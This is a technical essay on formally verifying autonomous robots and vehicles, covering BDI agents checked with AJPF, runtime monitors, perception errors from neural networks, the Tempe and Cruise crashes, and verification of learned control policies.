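Losing the belief `safe` triggers the agent's plan for braking. Suppose the agent starts with the car 45 metres behind the leader. With the numbers above, that is far enough to avoid a collision if both cars brake immediately, which takes 33.75 metres, but too close to continue for another half second, so the collision proof requires the car to brake. But the agent never had the belief `safe`, so it can't lose it, and apparently nothing would trigger the plan.

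When the agent orders the car to brake, another component decides how hard. The simulation used a random braking value, but the collision proof requires a value of at least b.

AJPF could check that the agent eventually brakes whenever it doesn't believe `safe`, but the collision proof requires braking by a deadline, and AJPF can't express deadlines. An engineer would have to add a timed check, as Kamali and colleagues did with Uppaal for vehicle platoons.

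The choice of ε also affects how well the car drives. Raising ε from half a second to one second would increase the required gap from 55 to 77 metres. In connected cars, ε has to include the time spent waiting for a radio update. Loos, Witmer and colleagues analyse the choice of timeout in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*. A longer timeout makes an update more likely to arrive, but reduces how hard the car can safely accelerate.

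Another way to close the gap is refinement, which means showing that a detailed design keeps the guarantees of a simpler model. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* describes a controller refined from an abstract description of safe controllers. Its safety proof, also done in KeYmaera, covers the controller and the car together. Applying refinement to the Gwendolen agent would require showing that the agent, the abstraction engine and the brakes together do only what the collision proof allows.

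### Four tools for one rover

The cruise-control example needed two tools, but a robot with many components may need more. Heterogeneous verification means verifying each component with the method that suits it.

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues tried this on a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020). People on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, and a message takes 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. In the simulation, a Gwendolen agent drives the rover between waypoints A, B and C. The agent should skip a waypoint when the radiation there is high, and keep the arm and mast closed in strong wind.

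The rover's software uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. The team used four tools:

| Tool | What it examined | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF | The agent's code | After ordering a move to A, the agent eventually believes that it is at A |
| Dafny, a program verifier | A model of how the agent responds to its surroundings | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
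| FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | A model of the messages to and from the wheels, arm and mast | Every goal sent to one of them eventually gets a result |
| ROSMonitoring | Messages in the running simulation | No proof; it checks each run as it happens |

Cardoso and colleagues don't report how long the checks took or how much work they required. Engineers do have to maintain several descriptions of the same rover, which adds work. The Dafny model contains its own version of the agent, and no proof shows that it makes the same choices as the Gwendolen program. If a programmer changes one version but not the other, both proofs can remain valid even though they no longer apply to the same rover.

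The AJPF and FDR4 results also don't fully connect. The AJPF result requires the agent to eventually believe `at(A)`, so unless the agent records its own arrival, the check must assume that moves succeed. The FDR4 result doesn't support this assumption, because a node can return a result reporting failure.

The Dafny condition for interpreting the weather has a different gap. As printed, it requires the environment to count as "Fine" if the wind speed and radiation are both below 5, but it doesn't restrict the result when either is 5 or higher. A method that always returned "Fine" would satisfy it, so the condition should also require both values to be below 5 whenever the result is "Fine".

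Dafny also proved that the rover is never at waypoint B when the radiation there is too high. In the model, the radiation at B decays over time. If the model never lets it rise, the proof doesn't cover a rover that is already at B when a new source appears.

The team considered formal verification of the C++ and Python code infeasible, so they only tested the rest of the system, using simulation and monitors. They also assumed that the battery never runs out, and they didn't use a physical rover. They left linking the four sets of results to future work. The study therefore supports giving each component its own method, but it doesn't prove that the rover completes its mission safely.

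### Contracts between nodes

Several of the same researchers had already proposed a way to make these links explicit. In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) give each node a contract that lists what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. They write the contracts in first-order logic, which lets them make statements about every object of a given kind. Engineers can then check each node against its contract with any suitable method, including testing.

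If node 1 sends its output to node 2, an engineer has to show that the guarantee of node 1 implies the assumption of node 2. With i for the input of node 1 and o for its output:

∀i ∀o: G₁(i, o) → A₂(o)

Suppose the node that estimates a rover's position guarantees an error of at most 0.5 metres, while the node that plans its route assumes an error of at most 0.3 metres. Both nodes may meet their own contracts, but the guarantee does not imply the assumption, because an error of 0.4 metres satisfies only the guarantee. An engineer can find this mismatch before running the rover, then either improve the estimate or leave more space around obstacles.

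A contract detects a mismatch between components only if someone has written the relevant condition into it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave thruster impulses in pound-force seconds and another expected newton-seconds. Both programs would have satisfied a contract that required only a positive number.

Someone also has to translate between a contract and the tool that checks it. A contract can cover every waypoint in one statement, but AJPF needs a separate formula for each, so Cardoso and colleagues wrote three versions of their property about moving. Their AJPF results would not cover a fourth waypoint added to the map, although the contract would.

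### Watching the assumptions during operation

Engineers can't prove every assumption before a robot starts work, but a run-time monitor can check an assumption while the robot operates. ROSMonitoring places its monitors between nodes, so the relevant messages must pass through them. Cardoso and colleagues used it to check that the running simulation satisfied the condition they had used in Dafny. The monitor checks only behaviour that occurs while it is running, but it is fast enough to stay in place after deployment.

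Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed a related method, ModelPlex, which derives a monitor from a verified hybrid program. The monitor checks whether the real system still behaves as the model allows, so engineers know when the proof applies.

Monitors work better for some assumptions than for others. For example, a monitor can never show that "the rover eventually reaches A" is false, because the rover might still arrive later. An engineer has to replace "eventually" with a deadline so that the monitor can detect a violation.

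Checking whether `safe` is true requires an independent source of information. If the monitor uses the same faulty radar as the agent, it will make the same mistake.

A warning can also come too late. In the cruise-control example, the proof assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 9 m/s², the required gap is 61 metres instead of 55. A follower 56 metres behind can detect that the assumption is false only once the leader is braking, and may then have no safe option left. An engineer can choose a higher B in advance, but cars would then always have to drive further apart.

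In his 2021 talk *Verifying autonomous systems*, which shares its title with the earlier article, Fisher criticised the common practice of building a system, letting it act freely, and relying on a monitor to flag anything bad. He recommended verifying the agent's decisions, testing or monitoring the control system, and testing the whole system in practice. Monitoring a proof's assumptions fits this advice because the proof already covers the agent's choices when those assumptions hold. The agent still needs a verified plan for when the monitor raises an alarm.

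After an alarm, engineers need to know what the agent believed and why. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. All the robot's information goes to a "Central Executive", which contains a BDI agent and a component that explains its decisions. The explainer stores raw sensor data along with the beliefs the agent formed from it. An investigator could use these records to check whether `safe` was true when the agent acted on it.

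The explainer could also test an instruction without carrying it out. If an inspector asks why the robot can't go to a certain waypoint, the agent evaluates the instruction, and the explainer reports that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. This tests one instruction at a time, whereas AJPF can cover every choice. The feature also requires changing the agent's reasoning cycle, so an engineer would have to repeat any AJPF checks done with the old cycle. Luckcuck and colleagues hadn't built the architecture and present no proofs about it.

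### Can proofs in different logics be joined?

AJPF proves statements about sequences of program states, KeYmaera about continuous motion, and FDR4 about sequences of messages. The same word can therefore mean different things in two proofs.

In AJPF, "always" means in every state of the program, while in KeYmaera it means at every instant, including the time between two program states. If an agent makes a decision every half second, a car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres between decisions. The term εv<sub>f</sub>, which is missing from the preprint, accounts for this distance and is therefore the main link between the agent's separate decisions and the car's continuous motion.

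Combining two proofs is sound if an engineer can express both results in one logic without changing their meaning. Dennis and colleagues did this for the rescue robots, where yes-or-no statements could represent both the beliefs and the physical facts. For platoons, Kamali and colleagues proved a theorem that justifies combining AJPF with Uppaal for certain kinds of requirement.

Dennis and colleagues describe combining results this way as straightforward, which is fair for the rescue robots, but they give no comparable theorem for cruise control. An engineer could write the KeYmaera result as a premise, "if the car always obeys the distance rule, it never collides", and use AJPF to help show that the car obeys the rule. The logic would then be simple, but most of the work would be in showing that "obeys the distance rule" means the same for the agent's program as for the moving car.

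*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) describes combining separate proofs and tests as an open problem for robots and vehicles in general. It says existing methods often use incompatible abstractions and make different assumptions about the environment. It proposes symbolic descriptions of objects and their relations that testing, proof and monitoring could share. The article is a research agenda and doesn't demonstrate such a system.

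### Adding test results to a proof

Tests can support an assumption but can't establish it with certainty. If a proof depends on several assumptions, an engineer can add up the probabilities that each one fails. The total is an upper limit on the probability that at least one fails, even if the failures are related.

Dennis and colleagues hope to prove, for example, that if sensors and actions are each 98% reliable, the agent will avoid believing that it is in a bad state 97% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but the 97% doesn't follow from the assumptions alone. Two failure rates of 2% add up to 4%, which guarantees only 96%. Reaching 97% would also require showing that some failures coincide or that the agent recovers from some of them.

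What the percentage refers to also matters. If each sensor reading independently has a 98% chance of being correct, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of 35 readings is wrong, and a car may take that many in a few seconds.

The failure rates have to come from tests. If a component passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. If a proof has three assumptions, each supported by 1,000 such tests, the engineer can be at least 85% confident that all three limits are correct, in which case the conclusion fails at most 0.9% of the time. To support a failure rate of one in a million for a single assumption, the engineer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

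Farrell and colleagues outline a different way to combine the evidence, using a measure of confidence in the whole system based on the methods engineers used for each node. The measure could help an engineer find the weakest part of an argument. But a high score for formal proof doesn't mean a low probability of failure if the proof depends on an untested assumption.

Fisher warned in his talk that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that we don't know by how much. One response is to compare different kinds of evidence, as Webster and colleagues did when they compared their AJPF model of an aircraft encounter with a flight simulator. Close agreement would have increased confidence in both, but it wouldn't have produced a failure rate.

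The statistics also apply only to conditions like those tested. A thousand successful tests of a distance sensor in dry weather don't show how often it fails in fog, and the proofs about the agent and the car's motion can't either.

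## What does the proof still show when perception is learned?

In most self-driving cars, neural networks turn camera images into statements such as "pedestrian ahead". AJPF's main result is that the junction agent enters the junction only when it believes there is a safe gap and no road user. AJPF checked the agent with these percepts both present and absent, so the result holds whether they come from a neural network, a radar threshold or a random process.

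The theorem that the rescue robot finds the person no longer applies when perception is learned, because it assumes correct sensors and no one can expect a trained network to be right at every moment. An engineer can only measure how often the network was right on a particular set of images, so "the sensors are correct" becomes a statistical claim that may stop being true when conditions change.

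Some belief-relative results weaken too. Kamali and colleagues gave their platoon agent only the inputs they expected from a working vehicle, and Dennis and colleagues let percepts change only when the agent acts. A network may detect a vehicle in one frame, a bicycle in the next and nothing in the third, between two of the agent's actions. Proofs made under those restrictions don't cover this, so engineers who connect a network to a verified agent should repeat the check with percepts that can change between actions.

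### From wrong percepts to wrong actions

Suppose a car's network reports `safe` in 1% of unsafe situations, and the agent acts on the report. In 1,000 unsafe situations, the car will take about 10 unsafe actions. More verification of the agent won't reduce this number, because the agent already meets its requirement. If each car meets one unsafe situation a day, a fleet of 1,000 cars will take about 10 unsafe actions a day, as many as a single car takes in almost three years.

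Cars look at the road many times a second, which helps only if the mistakes are unrelated. If a network misses an obstacle in 2% of frames, the probability of three misses in a row is:

- 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008 if the misses are independent;
- 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 if each miss makes the next one 50% likely;
- 0.02 if they are fully correlated, so that a network that misses the first frame misses them all.

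The first and last figures differ by a factor of 2,500, and an engineer can't tell from the 2% error rate alone which is closer to the truth. Misses are often related, because the glare or unusual shape that caused the first one is still there a tenth of a second later.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed how the software had classified her:

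1. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle.
2. Over the next four seconds, the classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each change made the software ignore her earlier positions when it predicted her path, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, the software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised the danger. It then held back braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms.
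4. With 0.2 seconds left, it began to slow the car and sounded an alarm. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed.

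A verified agent would probably also have kept the car's speed until the last 1.2 seconds, even if it were required to believe `path_clear` to do so. The software was predicting that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path, so a `path_clear` percept based on that prediction would have been present. An agent with a separate percept for an object whose classification keeps changing could have slowed down earlier, but an engineer would have had to include that percept.

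The one-second delay is different because it was a decision about how to act on a correct belief. In a Gwendolen program, the delay would appear in a plan, but AJPF still might not have reported a violation. The natural requirement is □(B hazard → ◇A brake), and an agent that waits a second before braking satisfies it. As with cruise control, only a timed check would rule out the delay.

The car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph when the delay began. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², with no brake lag, it would still have hit her at a little under 20 mph. So a better decision layer could have made the crash less severe, but preventing it required better perception or an earlier response to uncertainty.

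### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report to their boards was published in 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and responded by trying to leave the traffic lane.

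An agent with a proof of □(A pull_over → B side_impact) would have done exactly the same. A more cautious requirement would be:

□(A pull_over → B nobody_under_car)

This helps only if `nobody_under_car` depends on evidence that the space is empty. If the abstraction engine adds the belief whenever the network isn't tracking a pedestrian, it will add it when the network loses track of her, even if she is still under the car.

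A human driver who had just seen someone fall in front of the car would assume the person was still there. An agent can do the same by storing the belief `person_ahead` and deleting it only when it sees the person somewhere else. AJPF could check that the agent never moves off while it has this belief. So a verified agent could have acted differently here even though the system misclassified the collision, provided the system had recognised the woman before the car hit her and someone had thought to write the requirement. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision.

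### Putting the errors into the model

Engineers can measure a network's mistakes and include them in the model. Webster and colleagues used a single detection rate of 95% for their unmanned aircraft. A confusion matrix is more informative because it is a table that counts, for each true state, how often the network reported each possible state.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses such a table to calculate the probability that a system meets a requirement written in temporal logic. The controller takes the network's output to be true, much as a simple Gwendolen agent does with its percepts.

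*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method that designs the controller using the network's error rates, taken from confusion matrices. It uses probabilistic model checking to find a controller that meets the requirements despite those errors. The paper applies the method to a robot that has to avoid collisions and to a car that has to keep its driver attentive. Such a controller can compensate for a weak network, for example by waiting longer, whereas a proof over all percepts does not distinguish common mistakes from rare ones.

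Several of the same researchers then studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, and tested the network on 11,108 images. The results for heading were:

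| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages become transition probabilities in a model for PRISM, which calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees from the line. The model doesn't contain the camera or the network, so its size doesn't depend on the network's size.

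Suppose that, in the published model, the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing right, but the network reports that it is on the line and pointing left. The controller orders a right turn, which would be correct if the report were true but takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The combined error rates for heading and distance mean that the controller orders this turn about 9.5% of the time from that position. A belief-relative proof of the controller would still succeed, because each of those turns is correct given the report.

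Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard, which uses values inside the network to flag images that the network is likely to get wrong. When an image is flagged, the system takes another, and it aborts after too many flagged images in a row. About 82% of the images passed. Among those, 76% of the headings were correct, compared with 70% overall, and the chance of the wrong turn in the example fell to about 4.7%.

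They report that aborting is very unlikely, but their model treats each new image as an independent attempt. With the published code's limit of ten failures, the probability that all ten attempts fail is then about 3 in 100 million. If whatever made the first image fail also made the other nine fail, the probability would be 18%.

The measured rates are uncertain. None of the 2,101 images produced a case of "left" reported as "right", but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but left out every transition that hadn't occurred in the data. The calculation with intervals also became too slow beyond four steps, whereas PRISM handled 30 steps in under a tenth of a second with single rates.

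### Using intervals instead of single rates

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give the model checker a range for each probability. Their example is a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, and their method has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 metres wide.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. For 95% confidence in 42 bins at once, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.9%.
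3. Widen each interval, because the network detects the obstacle more often at the near end of a bin than at the far end. A curve fitted to all the data provides an estimate of the difference.

PRISM then finds the highest and lowest probabilities of avoiding a collision that the intervals allow. If the widening in step 3 is large enough, the true probability lies between these two values with the chosen confidence. The researchers assume that it is and leave a theoretical justification to future work.

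Tests of the method used the CARLA driving simulator and the YOLO11 object detector. A set of 500 approaches at 6 m/s produced 181,000 data points. In 500 separate runs, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and crashed 330 times. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the true crash rate.

The braking system was plainly unsafe, so the experiment tested whether the method gives valid limits. For every bin width tried, the method's range contained the interval from the test runs. The result from a model with single rates never contained the true value, and confidence intervals without the third step worked only for small bins.

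The 181,000 data points provide less evidence than the same number of independent points would. Each approach contributed about 360, or roughly nine per 5-metre bin, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. A standard confidence interval is calculated as if the points were independent, so it is too narrow. The widening in step 3 may have compensated for this in the simulator, but it has a different purpose.

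### Sets of possible states

When a network can't determine an aircraft's heading exactly, it can report every heading that is still plausible. Conformal prediction is a way to choose how large this set has to be. In its simplest form, an engineer measures the network's error on 99 examples that it wasn't trained on, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. At least 95% of the time, the error on a new example will be no larger than the 95th error in this list. This holds for any network if the old and new examples are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely.

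*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such sets with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. Suppose the aircraft is either at the left edge of the taxiway pointing left or at the right edge pointing right. The first state requires a right turn and the second a left turn. No action is safe in both, so the system has to stop or call a person.

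The test of the shield used 5,500 images from a simulated robot on a taxiway, including 15% for calibrating the sets. The new shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that used only the network's single best guess. With sets that contain the true state 95% of the time, the robot also completed its task more often. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed the task less often than with the simpler shield.

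These percentages apply to single images. Over 30 independent images, 95% coverage gives a 21% chance that every set contains the true state, and 99.5% coverage gives an 86% chance.

A system that relies on the network throughout a journey needs a guarantee for the whole journey. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats each journey as one example, so related errors within a journey don't invalidate the guarantee. The obvious alternative is to divide the permitted error among the steps, but 95% confidence over 100 steps then requires 99.95% confidence at each step, which takes at least 1,999 calibration journeys.

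They also set different error limits for different states, because a camera may blur at high speed and a laser scanner may get misleading reflections at certain angles. They then calculate every position the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within these limits. In tests with a simple simulated car and a one-tenth-scale racing car, these limits gave significantly smaller ranges of positions than limits that depended only on time.

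### Working out what perception has to get right

The methods described so far start with the network's errors and calculate the risk. An engineer can also start with the safety requirement and calculate which errors the system can tolerate. In assume-guarantee reasoning, people often write the assumptions by hand, as Dennis and colleagues did for the rescue robot's sensors. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the assumption automatically for the taxiing aircraft.

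Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the safety requirement. The weakest assumption A is the one for which

M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P if and only if M₂ ⊨ A.

Any network that satisfies A keeps the aircraft safe, and any network that violates A can lead to a violation of P. To find A, the researchers first check that the controller is safe with perfect perception. An algorithm then explores M₁ with every possible report from the network, marks the states in which P fails, and works backwards to find the reports that make failure unavoidable. A consists of all the report sequences that avoid those reports.

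No one can prove that TaxiNet satisfies A, for the same reason no one can prove that it is always right. But a monitor can check the reports and intervene before one of them violates A. Because A refers to the aircraft's true position, which the system doesn't know, the researchers also derive a stricter version that refers only to the network's reports.

For example, in the earlier taxiing model, the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the line and pointing left, so the controller turns it right. If the network repeats this report, the controller will turn the aircraft further right, past the limit. The monitor has a record of where the aircraft started and which turns the controller ordered, so it can block the second report without observing the taxiway.

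This guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft's movement, not on any sample of images, so it would hold in fog. But if a gust of wind had really turned the aircraft left, the second report would have been correct and the monitor would have blocked the turn that the aircraft needed. The researchers use measured error rates only to estimate how often a monitor would intervene.

### When conditions change

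All the statistical methods assume that the images the system processes later will resemble those used to measure its errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption in the first taxiing study and describe relaxing it as a challenging task for future research.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much it matters. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network reported the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images, but in only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far during two stretches of 20 steps each, given at least a 90% chance that it started on the line and pointing straight ahead:

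| Lighting | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An engineer who calibrated the system only with bright images would have expected an error rate of 3%.

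The network's errors on dark images also tend to be in the same direction. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network classified 499 dark images correctly but reported that the aircraft was pointing left for 621. A controller that receives this error twice in a row turns right twice. The pooled model in effect draws the lighting independently at each step, so it assigns a low probability to a long run of dark images.

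One remedy is to use a separate model for each condition. Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the probability of error in each stretch is at most ε, whatever the lighting, then the probability of at least one error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. With ε at 3%, the limit for ten stretches is about 26%. The rule requires each stretch to leave the aircraft in a state from which the same limit applies to the next. It also requires an expert to list the possible conditions, so models for bright and dark don't cover a wet taxiway that reflects the lights.

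A change in the agent, like a change in the weather, can make the calibration data unrepresentative of what the robot sees. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated their sets with data from a robot that chose its actions at random. Because the shielded robot chooses differently, it sees different parts of the taxiway, so they don't claim to have proved the safety guarantee they wanted for each action. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would be enough. Rewriting a verified agent's plan may therefore require new calibration data as well as a new run of AJPF.

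Another option is to update the controller during operation. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS so that when engineers update the network, the system uses the new network's measured error rates to produce a new controller. This helps only after someone has collected and labelled images from the new conditions, so it can't help when a condition such as fog first appears.

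On that morning, the system has to recognise that its measurements no longer apply. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues' agenda for robots and vehicles recommends monitoring during operation and a safe fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a perception component should state the conditions in which it is reliable, attach a measure of uncertainty to each output, and report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. Neither paper tests how reliably a component could do this.

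A BDI agent could use such reports without any change to its language. For the junction, an engineer could require:

□(A enter → (B safe_gap ∧ B conditions_known))

AJPF can check this for every combination of the two percepts. But the component that supplies `conditions_known` will also make mistakes, and they may coincide with the network's. If that component fails to recognise 5% of foggy scenes, and the network most often reports a false gap in those same scenes, the car will still enter when both beliefs are wrong.

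The agent also needs something safe to do when the conditions are unknown. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't, so its agent may need different plans for light traffic, heavy traffic and a blocked hard shoulder. AJPF can check the agent's choice between those plans, even when a network supplies all the percepts.

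## Can the decisions themselves be learned and still be verified?

The agents described so far choose between plans that people wrote, and people leave gaps in them. The satellite's programmers wrote no plan for a second fault just after an abort, and the first platoon agent had none for a failed lane change. A system that learns its decisions may find responses that nobody thought to write. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that gives an action for every situation.

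A high reward doesn't show that a system meets its requirements, though. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) study simulated drones that learn to capture three targets. A team earns 10 points per target and another 100 for capturing all three, and loses 1 point per collision. A team that crashes ten times but captures all three targets earns about 120 points, while a team that never crashes and captures nothing ends slightly below zero.

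Temporal logic can forbid the crashes outright. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy. The paper prints this rule as □C<sub>busy</sub> ⇒ ¬C, which lacks brackets after the □ and so applies only if the room is busy forever. Even when the decisions are learned, someone must still write the requirement correctly.

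Engineers have four main ways to connect such a requirement to learned decisions. They can keep the BDI agent and learn parts of it, verify the neural network, verify a readable copy of the network, or filter the network's actions.

### Keeping the agent and learning parts of it

The smallest change is to let a network choose between plans that people have written. Suppose a car's agent has one plan for overtaking, with the guard `B safe_gap`, and another for staying behind. The network sends its choice to the agent as a percept, `prefer(overtake)` or `prefer(follow)`. AJPF can check both percepts in every situation, so it covers every choice the network could make. A proof of □(A overtake → B safe_gap) still holds after engineers retrain the network.

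Liveness requirements can still fail. For example, if the network always selects following, the car never overtakes the tractor. The car's performance also depends on the plans, because the network can select only manoeuvres that someone has written.

Learning new plans gives the agent more freedom. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey ways of combining learning with BDI agents, most of which start with a fixed set of plans. If a learned component adds a plan, the agent becomes a different program, and the old proofs no longer apply. Checking the new plan alone isn't enough, because it may interact badly with an old one, as in the satellite that tried to go to two places at once. A safe update would have four steps:

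1. Keep the old program in control.
2. Add the new plan to a copy.
3. Repeat every AJPF check on the copy, including any new percepts that the plan uses.
4. Switch to the copy only if every check succeeds.

If an agent had ten requirements and each took as long to check as the slowest satellite check, step 3 would take about 13 hours. No published work seems to demonstrate this whole procedure with AJPF, so its practical limits are unknown.

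A language model can also write the plans. If it writes them in Gwendolen before deployment, AJPF can check them just as it checks plans written by a person. The formula that states the requirement should come from another source, because a model that writes both may encode the same wrong meaning of "give way" in each, and the proof would then succeed despite the error.

Plans written during operation need a faster check. *SPA* (2026) describes a restricted planning language for software agents. A plan can read data, branch, repeat steps and act, but its conditions can't contain arbitrary computation, so a checker can decide whether the plan is safe without running it. "Safe" here refers to the flow of information. Such a check could reject a plan that reads a customer's private file and emails a summary to a stranger, but it doesn't show that a robot following a plan would avoid a collision.

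Plan length is another limit. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, which are typical of household robots and customer service. Plans of 50 to 500 or more actions, as in software engineering, are beyond existing methods.

In their agenda for systems that use language models, Zheng and colleagues recommend using the models as assistants and checking their outputs independently wherever correctness has a formal definition. Checking is much harder if the language model makes the decisions itself. Agiollo and Omicini point out that several agents of this kind store their understanding of the world as text. AJPF can try a percept such as `safe_gap` as both present and absent, but it can't try every possible sentence of the kind "the road looks clear apart from some spray".

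### Verifying the network itself

An engineer can instead leave out the BDI agent and analyse the neural policy directly. Checking single outputs isn't enough, because each action changes what the network receives next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) therefore argues that verification has to account for the interaction between a policy and its environment. A common method is reachability analysis:

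1. Start with a range of possible states, such as every distance from 4 to 6 metres from a wall.
2. Push this range through the network, layer by layer, to find the range of possible actions.
3. Combine the states and actions with the equations of motion to find the range of next states.
4. Repeat for each time step, and check that no range includes an unsafe state.

The calculated ranges are over-approximations, so an alarm may be false. Suppose a network makes a robot move half the remaining distance to the wall at each step. From 4 to 6 metres away, the robot moves 2 to 3 metres. A simple calculation treats the distance and the move as independent. It therefore combines the shortest distance with the longest move, and the longest distance with the shortest move:

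| Step | True distance from the wall | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 to 6 m | 4 to 6 m |
| 1 | 2 to 3 m | 1 to 4 m |
| 2 | 1 to 1.5 m | −1 to 3.5 m |

After two steps, the calculation includes a crash that can't happen. An exact calculation would keep the link between the distance and the move, but would take longer.

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) try the quick method first. If it can't give an answer, they describe the network and its surroundings with exact constraints, including yes-or-no variables that record which neurons are active. In their small example, the quick method shows only that the output is at most 3 after three steps, while the exact method shows that it is always 0.

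Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, split the problem when the ranges are too wide. They divide a range of states in two, or treat the active and inactive cases of a neuron separately, and calculate narrower ranges for each part. The table gives examples from both studies:

| System | Size | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander (Hosseini and colleagues) | Two recurrent layers of 32 units | 10 | An answer in 7 to 9 minutes |
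| Pole balanced on a cart (Hosseini and colleagues) | Two recurrent layers of 16 units | Unlimited | Proved in under 12 seconds |
| Cruise control (Akinwande and colleagues) | 6 state variables | 50 | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Unicycle (Akinwande and colleagues) | 4 state variables | 50 | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Quadrotor (Akinwande and colleagues) | 12 state variables | 50 | No tool succeeded |
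| Spacecraft docking (Akinwande and colleagues) | 4 state variables | 40 | No tool succeeded |

Fifty steps last only five seconds at ten decisions per second, whereas AJPF's proofs cover runs of any length. To prove the result for runs of unlimited length, Hosseini and colleagues found an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves. This doesn't always work. With a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks on the pole timed out after 10,000 seconds, although that network has as many recurrent units as the one with two layers of 16. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can decide every requirement on unlimited runs for systems of this kind.

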